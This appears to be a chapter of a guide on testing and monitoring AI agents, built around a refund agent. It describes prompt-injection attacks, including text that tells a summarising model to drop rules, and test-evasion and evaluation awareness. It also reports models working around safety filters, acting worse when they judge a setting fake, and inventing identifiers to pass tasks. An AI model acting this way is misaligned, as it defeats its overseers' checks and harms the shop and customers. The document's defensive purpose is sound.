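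Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* independently supports the second step. It warns that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take actions that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its boundaries unclear. The refund agent's credential fits this description, since it works exactly as the payment company designed it.

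But Exabeam's check would also miss some harm of this kind. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the affected data to an outsider. The agent was allowed to use each of these tools, so comparing its actions with its role would reveal nothing wrong unless the role description limited which records it could delete or where it could send email.

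Exabeam has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells Agent Behavior Analytics, which monitors agents in use, and it presents verification as the stage before monitoring. Praxen is free, but Exabeam benefits when buyers believe they need verification as well as monitoring. That is a good reason to examine each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Red teams that attack written rules

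The first step holds for vulnerability scanners but not for AI red teaming, which often tries to make agents break written rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 competition in which participants scored by making agents violate their deployment policies. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the goal was to make it buy a gun. An attacker could succeed without breaking any software, because the agent would be using its purchasing tool normally to buy something its instructions prohibited.

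Nakash and colleagues went further and derived their attacks from the policies. They ran an agent without a policy on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They compared its actions with the correct ones and inspected every difference by hand to see whether it was a real violation. For a retailer, they wrote a new rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and then tried to get round it. The attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o and up to 46.7% against Qwen. This method is close to what a verifier does, except that the customers try to make the agent break the policy.

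The security test differs somewhat from verification. It used only 20 of the 50 airline tasks, because in the other 30 the customer's request didn't lead to a breach. A verifier would care about those 30 too, since an agent can fail them by refusing a legitimate request. The test also didn't count an agent's mistakes as successful attacks. If the agent tried to make a forbidden cancellation but called the wrong tool, the attack counted as a failure because the attacker gained nothing.

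So a red team can work from the written rules and still skip many of them. It will concentrate on prohibitions that someone would benefit from breaking, and it has little reason to check, for example, whether every customer gets a reply.

### Excessive agency as a vulnerability

The second step depends on what the word "vulnerability" covers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, counted excessive permissions as a vulnerability well before Exabeam's announcement. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever the cause, such as prompt injection, a poor model or badly written instructions. Google's Android Developers guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also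 calls overly broad permissions a critical vulnerability.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes, and the refund agent could suffer from all of them:

- Excessive functionality means tools or functions that the job doesn't require, such as a general tool for sending web requests.
- Excessive permissions give a useful tool too much access, as the unlimited credential does.
- Excessive autonomy lets the agent take high-impact actions without independent approval. If a $5,000 refund could go out before a member of staff had seen it, the agent would have this problem.

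OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. An attacker sends an email that makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could prevent this with a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every message. Any of these would also stop the assistant from forwarding private mail by mistake. OWASP also recommends that the systems behind the agent, not the model, decide what to allow. A capped credential does this for the refund agent. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they reduce the damage without preventing it.

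Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency has since risen from sixth place to third in the list's August 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views for that edition against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the incident count would also be low if the experts overrated the risk. Either way, many recorded incidents fall under other headings, some of which, such as misinformation, don't require an attacker.

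OWASP has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already discussed excessive agency and wanted to go deeper. Their list has one entry for misuse of legitimate tools and another for abuse of identities and privileges, which covers leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the framework also introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

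As worded, the second step is therefore false by OWASP's definition, because the excessive permission is itself the vulnerability. Exabeam almost certainly knows this, since its chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, founded OWASP's list for language models, and Praxen labels its findings with OWASP's categories. The risk already had a name, so anything new in Agent Behavior Verification must be the method.

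A tester can use the method to determine how much agency is too much, which a general list doesn't specify. OWASP describes excessive functions and permissions as ones that the system's intended operation doesn't need. Permission to refund $5,000 is excessive for an agent that sells kettles but may be normal for one that sells cars. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems in general, can't contain one shop's refund limit, so somebody has to write down the agent's role and compare the agent with it. Exabeam's conclusion therefore still holds, but its second step should be that an excessive permission is a vulnerability that a tester can't recognise without knowing what the agent is for.

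### Testing before and after release

The claim about timing is the weakest part of the argument. The UK government already asks for an outside test before public beta, and the 2025 competition included several unreleased models. SiliconANGLE nonetheless repeated Exabeam's distinction, reporting that scanning and red teaming probe an agent once it is running.

Red teaming doesn't have to wait for release, because the shop can run its agent in a test environment for weeks before any customer writes to it. But red teaming does need a running agent, whereas Praxen can examine the files of an agent that has never run.

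Verification also continues after release. Praxen can read the records of an agent already in use, and Exabeam's *Open source security for an increasingly agentic world* recommends reviewing agents again as their implementation changes. Exabeam also applies its question about the agent's role to live agents, and its *What's New in New-Scale July 2026* (2026) lists whether behaviour matched the intended role among the things security teams need to see.

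Praxen's scoring also conflicts with the claim. Praxen rates an agent from 0 to 5 in six categories and takes a weighted average. One category, weighted at 15%, covers whether there is evidence of adversarial testing and whether the findings led to changes. Scoring 0 there instead of 5 lowers the overall score by 0.75 points (5 × 0.15). A developer who runs Praxen before release, as Exabeam advises, can therefore lose points for not having done the red teaming that the announcement places at runtime.

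### One set of runs, two counts

Verification and penetration testing differ more reliably in how they define failure than in their timing or tools. For example, six of the 20 runs with the testers' best email ended in a payment. Suppose that in the other 14, the agent passed the email to staff ten times and ignored it four times.

A penetration tester would count six failures by the agent, because ignoring a thief costs the shop nothing. A verifier would count ten, because the email came from an address that was not on the order, and the repaired rule 5 requires the agent to pass such requests to staff. The four extra failures, where the agent ignored the email, matter because the next email from an unknown address may come from somebody who received a broken kettle as a present.

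If the shop had written neither rule 3 nor the repaired rule 5, the emails and the agent's responses would be the same and the tester would still count six failures, but the verifier would count none.

One team could do both jobs in a single exercise by scoring each run twice, provided the shop had written down its rules beforehand. The team would need someone who could write a deceptive email and someone who understood the refund policy. It would also have to report the two scores separately. A supplier could truthfully report a pass rate of 70%, 50% or 100% for these 20 runs, depending on who counted and which rules the shop had written.

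## What changes once the agent is in use

A pass rate describes one version of the agent on one set of emails. It can stop being accurate for the live agent when someone changes the agent, when its memory or conversation history changes, or when its customers or attackers change. It may also have been misleading from the start if the test was too unlike real use. The shop can plan new tests around its own changes, but it gets no notice when attackers adopt a new method.

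### Changes to the agent

Even a small edit to an agent's instructions can matter a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace software that OpenAI designed to lure agents into mistakes. Each model ran with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. A developer who cut such a policy to save space would have raised the rate of unauthorised transactions far more with the older model, so testing an edit on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

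A new model can follow one rule better and another worse. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Opus 5 to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily and was slightly more willing to bypass steps that needed a person's approval. After such an upgrade, the refund agent might follow its written limits more closely but be easier to fool with an email claiming that Dana in support had agreed. OpenAI found a similar mix on replayed coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials.

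The supplier can also change a hosted model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives two examples. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 and corrupted some of its output, while the interface that customers' programs used stayed the same. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Those marks are enough to break a program that expects only code.

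Announced updates can also make a test report ambiguous. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to its Astra card on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists an October update to it. The Astra card warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A report that says only "tested on GPT-6 Sol" doesn't identify the version tested. The shop should always record the date, and the exact version if the supplier provides one.

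### Changes to the agent's state

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long or too expensive, the program around the model often replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A model writes the summary to keep the task going, and may leave out an old instruction that seems unrelated to the task.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often compaction leads agents to break rules. Each test began with a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. The tests covered nine rules and seven models. No model broke a rule with the full history in view. After one compaction, the models broke rules 30% of the time on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash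 and Kimi-K2.5. For the purchase limit, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

Agents seem to break the rule because it is missing from the summary. They broke it 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long history without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen deleted it from the summary, and never when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Changing only the summarising model can therefore change how often an agent breaks rules.

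Most organizations would probably see lower violation rates than Chen did, because Chen kept the summaries very short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut the violation rate from 28% to 7%. Each model's main reported rate also comes from only 27 runs. But agents in long-term use go through compaction repeatedly, and four consecutive rounds raised the violation rate to 78%.

The effect also depends on where the rule appears. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the program preserves. The increase was 50 points when the rule came from a user and 45 when it came from memory. The shop's refund policy is probably in the system message and so protected. But suppose a staff member writes to the agent, "Don't refund this order until the courier replies." After several long emails, compaction produces a summary that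 mentions an angry customer and a $45 kettle but not the courier, and the agent issues the refund. Tests that use one short email at a time would miss this failure because they would never trigger compaction.

In Chen's remedy, the program copies each rule word for word back into the agent's context after every compaction. This cut violations to zero in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. However, a forged message from "the operator" cancelling the rule still worked 17% of the time. In the courier case, the shop would do better to put a hold on the order in the refund system, where the agent can't remove it.

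There is much less evidence about slow deterioration over hundreds of interactions. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, claims that typical pre-release tests, which run for fewer than 50 turns, capture only 25% of eventual drift cases. But Rath simulated the data, modelling 847 workflows and generating the labels for correct behaviour, and did not observe drift in any real agent. Parts of the paper obscure this. For example, one stated limitation is that the data come from "enterprise applications in financial services".

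The 25% appears to follow from when drift began in the simulation. The median was 73 interactions, and the earliest quarter of cases had begun by about the 52nd. Rath also calculates the index of drift over windows of 50 interactions, so a shorter test couldn't fill one. Different assumptions would have produced a different percentage. Long runs plausibly reveal problems that short ones miss, and Chen's repeated compactions are real evidence of one such problem, but the simulation doesn't show that the shop's own tests miss three quarters of such problems. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) uses real conversations and proposes two measures of drift, but doesn't yet provide a validated detector.

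### Changes in customers, data and attackers

An agent that hasn't changed at all can start failing more often. Suppose the refund agent mishandles 5% of requests from people who received a present and 0.1% of all other requests. In October, presents account for 2% of requests, so the overall failure rate is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

In January they account for 20%:

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

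A verifier who sampled October's emails would have measured the rate correctly, but it has since risen more than fivefold. OpenAI also found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in replays of its staff's coding conversations than in an earlier measurement, and it attributes the increase to a shift in the conversations.

The data that tools return can also change. If the payment company started reporting prices in cents, an agent that had only seen dollars might try to refund a hundred times the correct amount.

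Attackers also invent methods that earlier testers didn't know to try. Chen's paper, from June 2026, describes an attack on compaction in which the attacker plants text in something the agent reads, instructing the summarising model to leave the rule out. One fixed wording never worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a version that presented the omission as a way to save space worked 65% of the time. A team that tested the refund agent in the spring might well not have tried this attack.

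### Tests that were never like real use

Some failures first appear in use even though nothing has changed, because the test was too small or too artificial to reveal them. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, among other things, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A few hundred test runs would probably have missed this behavior.

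In principle, a model could exploit the difference in scale by misbehaving too rarely to show up in a test. Anthropic checked for this ability by telling models to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 runs of each of the three set-ups that gave it neither a source of randomness nor a procedure to follow, so this is not yet a practical worry.

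Models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Developers now report how often models recognise tests, which they usually measure by searching the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

OpenAI measured it while simulating the release of Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Astra produce that turn while another model imitated the tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through six artificial scenarios for the same card. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) quotes a figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview,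 gives a rate based on the model's internal activity.

| Model | Test | Sign of recognition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | In written reasoning | 9.6% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum effort | In written reasoning | 50.6% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment test | Stated by the model | about 9% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Main behavioural tests | In internal activity | about 29% of transcripts |

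These figures can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different tests that measured different things. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that even with a common method, rankings can change depending on which model produced the real-use transcripts used for comparison.

Astra's two rates suggest that realism helps, since replaying ordinary work raised suspicion much less often than scenarios built to tempt the model. But the replays still raised suspicion more often than the original conversations, which came from several models and had a rate of 0.76%. Some suspicion also doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic used a tool that translates Mythos 5.1's internal activity into words, and found the model treating a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

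It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of recognition in that model, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse. That may mean the model behaves worse when it does not recognise a test, or only that suspicion helps it detect bad requests.

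OpenAI tried to separate the two effects by discarding every task on which either model had voiced suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain its advantage, though unvoiced suspicion could explain part of it. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised the tests so often and there was so little time.

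An agent may also look worse in tests than in real use if it misbehaves because it thinks the environment is fake. In some of the transcripts that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5.1 internally treated the environment as fake and then took a forbidden action. A model that does this would be dangerous if it ever mistook a real customer for a fake one.

The shop should test the agent on old customer emails, with personal details changed, rather than on invented ones about "Test Customer" and a $100.00 item. It should also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests and report those runs separately. If the shop had to set aside half of 300 runs without failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double from 1% to 2%.

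### A procedure for updates

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for a company to decide whether to adopt a new version of a model. The company first writes down what breakage it won't accept. It then groups its test cases by type of risk, runs each case several times, and records the versions of the model and prompt. It compares the result for each group with a limit set in advance. If a group falls outside its limit, the company holds the update for review and can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or fall back on another model before testing again.

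In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones, its fixed-format data must always be correct, and security tests must find no violations. The shop could similarly allow no forbidden payments or disclosures, while requiring the agent to handle more than 95% of ordinary refunds correctly. Separate limits keep a general improvement from hiding a new weakness, such as a greater tendency to treat the email about Dana as true.

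The procedure is sensible but has had only a small trial. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 coding prompts and ran each three to five times by hand on seven Claude models. Authentication and database code stayed stable between models, while structured output often changed. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they took as a hint that the model had silently changed. The failure could also have been chance, since a function that fails 20% of the time still passes all five runs about a third of the time.

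They set their limits by intuition, and acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to do it. Chance can also make a harmless update look worse. If the agent handles 96% of ordinary refunds correctly and an update makes no difference, it would still score 95% or less in 100 test runs about 37% of the time, so the shop would block more than a third of harmless updates. It is better to run the old and new versions on the same emails and have somebody read the cases that got worse.

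The procedure can't hold back a change that the supplier makes without notice, because customers are already using the new version. The shop can only run the same tests regularly and find out about the change afterwards.

### Which changes need which check

The shop needs new verification when a change could affect whether the agent follows its rules, and a new penetration test when a change affects what an attacker can reach, gain or try. The UK Health Security Agency's trigger, a significant change of architecture, is too narrow for agents, because a new model can respond differently to deceptive emails even when the architecture stays the same.

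| Change to the refund agent or its surroundings | New verification | New penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated model | Yes, for every rule that depends on the model | Yes, with new attacks as well as the old ones |
| Reworded instructions | Yes | Replay old attacks; test further if the wording affects whom the agent trusts |
| A tool for issuing gift cards | Yes, after adding rules for it | Yes |
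| A refund limit of $500 instead of $200 | Yes, including the credential's cap | Yes, because each theft could bring in more |
| Memory or a new summarising model | Yes, with long conversations | Yes, including planted text |
| A new rule, with the agent unchanged | Yes, for that rule | No |
| Many more requests about presents | Yes, on recent emails | No |
| A newly published method of attack | No | Yes, for that method |

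The proof about the refund filter still holds if the model changes, but the new gift-card tool might let the agent pay customers without going through the filter. The shop can save effort by making several changes at once, although a failure is then harder to trace to its cause.

The EU AI Act has its own test for when a change requires a new assessment, but it would probably not apply to the refund agent, since the Act doesn't list customer refunds as a high-risk use. For high-risk systems, the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, and a company that makes such a change to somebody else's system takes on the provider's duties. The Act also requires providers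 to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a post-market monitoring plan. Both requirements depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Under an amendment that EU legislators agreed in May 2026, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

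## Monitoring the agent in use

The shop won't hear about every change that could affect its agent, so it has to watch for the effects. A rule monitor compares each action with written rules and can stop a bad refund before the money leaves. A drift detector compares recent figures with earlier ones and can show that the agent is getting worse, but only after many refunds. Both depend on a good record of what the agent did.

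### What to record

Alongside Praxen, Exabeam offers Observra, a free tool for collecting telemetry, the data that a running system automatically collects about itself. Observra records model calls, tool use, handoffs between agents, tokens, cost, delays and errors, puts them into a common format, and sends them wherever the operator chooses. This data is enough to spot an agent that has become slow, expensive or prone to errors.

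Checking rules takes more detail. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, propose twelve fields for every event. For the $45 kettle refund, the shop might fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14 October, 10:02:31 |
| Actor | Refund agent |
| Tool | Refund tool |
| Action | Pay |
| Object | Order 5512 |
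| Recipient | Card used for the order |
| Source | Payment company's record of the order |
| Approval identifier | None |
| Session identifier | This email conversation |
| State before | $0 refunded |
| State after | $45 refunded |
| Trust domain | The shop's own systems, not the customer's email |

The program around the agent has all this information when it calls the tool, so recording it is easy. Leaving out a field can make a rule impossible to check. According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), if two histories look identical in the record but require different verdicts, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Without order numbers, for example, three $200 refunds on one espresso machine look the same as three $200 refunds on different orders.

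The source of each entry also matters. The approval identifier should come from the refund system because, as Ferrando points out, a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

### How a rule monitor works

Runtime verification means checking a running system's events, one by one, against formally stated rules. Ferrando describes the monitor as a machine with a state *q*, which is whatever it remembers of the history. When an event σ arrives, the monitor computes a new state and reads its verdict from that state:

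q′ = δ(q, σ)
verdict = λ(q′)

For the refund limit, the state is a list of orders, each with the amount refunded so far and any approvals. When the agent asks to pay a refund, the monitor picks out the rules that apply to refunds, looks up the order and works out the new total. It then allows the payment, blocks it, or lets it through and alerts a person.

Rule 6, on the total paid per order, becomes a formula about the past:

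□ ∀o, x: pay(o, x) ⟹ (paid(o) + x ≤ 200) ∨ ◆ approved(o, paid(o) + x)

Here pay(o, x) is a request to refund *x* dollars on order *o*, paid(o) is the sum of completed refunds on that order, and ◆ means "at some earlier time". The condition is that whenever the agent requests a refund, either the new total is at most $200 or staff have already approved that total. The monitor can decide immediately whether a request complies, because the condition depends only on the present and the past.

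If the agent splits the $500 refund for the espresso machine, the monitor works through these events:

| Event | Refunded before | Total if paid | Verdict | Refunded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests $200 | $0 | $200 | Allow | $200 |
| Agent requests $200 | $200 | $400 | Block | $200 |
| Agent requests $100 | $200 | $300 | Block | $200 |
| Staff approve a total of $500 | $200 | | | $200 |
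| Agent requests $300 | $200 | $500 | Allow | $500 |

The blocked requests don't add to the total, because no money moved. Ferrando warns against confusing attempts with completed effects. Suppose the agent drops a decimal point and requests $4,500 for the kettle. A monitor that counted attempts would block this request and then block the correct one for $45, because the $4,500 would already have put the order's total far over the limit. The shop should still log blocked attempts separately, since a customer whose emails keep producing them may be an attacker.

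The shop also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built checks that let an action through if the check crashes, so that a crash doesn't block good actions. For refunds, blocking the action is safer, because a customer can wait an hour but the shop may never recover money paid to a thief.

### What a finite record can settle

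Once the agent has paid $400 on one order without approval, nothing that happens later can undo the breach. A finite record can therefore prove that the agent broke a prohibition, but a report of no violation means only that the agent has not broken one so far.

A monitoring record can never prove a breach of a duty that has no deadline, such as a rule that every customer eventually gets a reply. However long a customer has waited, a reply could still come later.

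If the duty has a deadline of two working days, a monitor can check it using a log and a clock. The clock is needed because an agent that ignores an email produces no event, so a monitor that runs only when the agent acts would not detect the missed deadline.

Some rules that seem to be about the future can also be rewritten in terms of the past. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, do this for a rule from EU data protection law. After a customer asks the company to erase their data, the agent must never disclose it again. Their monitor looks for the violation instead:

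mentions(s) ∧ ◆ erasure(s)

The agent breaks the rule if it mentions customer *s* now and that customer asked for erasure earlier.

### How often rule monitors are right

A monitor that applies its rules perfectly can still flag the wrong actions if the rules are too broad or the record is poor. Three studies give some idea of how often this happens.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and requires the user to confirm if not. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model reconsider. Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average.

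With these rules, a simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions. Before, it had carried out 79% of those in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving agent also obeyed the traffic laws in every scenario tested.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. They gave these agents only risky instructions, so the test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. But when they inspected the 333 programs that the rules had flagged, they judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless and let them through. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results show how well the rules handle dangers that somebody has already described.

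A language model then wrote the rules. For the household robot, these rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases. The paper calls this figure precision, but the share of risky cases caught is normally called recall. Some rules were far too broad. Asked to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Kahani and colleagues tested a monitor on four agents, including a shopping assistant that issues refunds and sends marketing emails. The monitor labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves, adds the event to the history, and checks four data protection rules. It then forwards the event, blocks it, or removes the offending data. A customer's message saying "I already consented to marketing yesterday" doesn't count as consent, because only the application's own consent form can record consent.

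When the labels were perfect, the monitor stopped every violation and blocked no harmless conversations. That result mostly confirms that the rules were programmed correctly. In a more realistic test, with 10% of the data labels removed at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations of a given type. When wrong labels were added at the same rate, it raised false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. The reliability of a monitor that depends on labels is therefore limited by how accurately the labeling software assigns them.

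Still, tracking the history made a large difference. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in single messages, missed nearly all the violations that involved a lack of consent. It could detect an email address but could not determine whether the customer had agreed to its use.

Kekatos and colleagues tested five much more general rules, which required approval before an agent deleted things, disabled protections, paid money, sent data out, or changed devices or settings. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program for checking formulas about past events, so no agent ran during the test. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and STAC, a set of attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless.

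The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, so a monitor that blocked what it flagged would make a banking agent nearly useless.

The problem came largely from the records. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and lets it work alone, so the user can never approve anything. Every payment therefore counted as unapproved, and the rules amounted to a list of risky verbs. The refund agent would have the same problem if staff approved refunds by telephone and nobody recorded the calls.

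A narrower rule, which flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the customer's account data, did better. Compared with the general rule on payments, it cut false alarms in banking from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. But when the researchers planted a line that looked like an address book entry, as an attacker could, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the transfers it had caught. They fixed this by making the monitor trust a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line then never worked, and detection did not fall. An attacker who could tamper with the lookup tool would still get through.

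The timing of alerts also matters. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful action. In another 17.7% it fired only at that action, and in the rest it never fired. When a rule fires only at the last harmful action, a monitor can still prevent that action if it holds each one until it has been checked, but an email to a manager would arrive too late.

### Why most alerts can be false

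Even a seemingly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions, of which ten are bad. A monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

bad actions flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
good actions flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
share of alerts that are right: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a bad action. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the shop's staff will spend about 50 hours finding nine or ten bad actions, and they will probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

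Catching more of the bad actions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor caught all ten, that share would still be about 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one good action in 10,000.

A second check on the flagged actions can achieve much of this. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it will flag about nine bad actions and ten good ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts will be real. But two language models reading the same email probably won't make independent mistakes, so a second check that looks at different evidence, such as the payment records, is likely to work better.

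The calculation applies mainly to monitors that have to judge something, such as whether an email looks suspicious. The rule on the total per order only requires simple arithmetic, so it should raise almost no false alarms if the records are right, and the shop can safely let it block payments automatically. A monitor whose alarms are usually false should only alert somebody. Kekatos and colleagues likewise consider their general rules suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for blocking.

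### What happens after a block

Blocking a bad refund protects the shop's money, but the customer still needs an answer. Dantas and colleagues consider this gap between stopping forbidden actions and completing tasks safely the most important finding about enforcement in their survey. In one study, a monitor intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

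*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The same model that ran the agent also checked each action before it was taken. It could reject the action and give a reason, and the agent could then try again.

The checker often recognised a bad action, but after nearly 85% of interventions the agent repeated itself or stalled instead of finding a good one. Agents also broke rules in ways that the checker was poorly equipped to notice, mostly by inventing identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer didn't want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent got full marks for the task.

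The survey's summary table overstates the finding by describing enforcement as reducing the rate of safe success. The larger model completed 0.0% of retail tasks safely without any checker and 0.6% with a checker that had the safety rules. For the smaller model on airline tasks, the rate rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. The agents almost never completed tasks safely without a checker, and blocking seldom turned an unsafe run into a safe one. Runs with blocking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study.

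More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Reddy and colleagues added four fixed checks, written as ordinary code, that run before an airline agent's tool calls on τ²-bench. With GPT-4o mini, an old, cheap model, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although that test was smaller and nobody has repeated it.

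Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, the airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbade it, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and receive no error. That mistake cannot be undone, so the task fails. Blocking the cancellation leaves the booking intact, which may be all that the task required. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a check had blocked something. Second, Reddy and colleagues counted a task as successful if the final database was right, whereas Sah and colleagues required that the agent had broken no safety rule along the way.

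The checks varied widely in precision. The check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while only 5% of another check's blocks were correct. The overall improvement did not show this variation, so the shop should measure each check's precision separately.

Steering the agent towards an allowed action may be better still. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that does this while the model is writing its tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

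If the monitor only refuses the refund for the espresso machine, the agent might try $150, then $100, then $50. The refusal should include the reason, that the total would exceed $200, and an instruction to send the request to staff. The shop should measure how many blocked requests end with the right refund as well as how many bad payments the monitor prevented.

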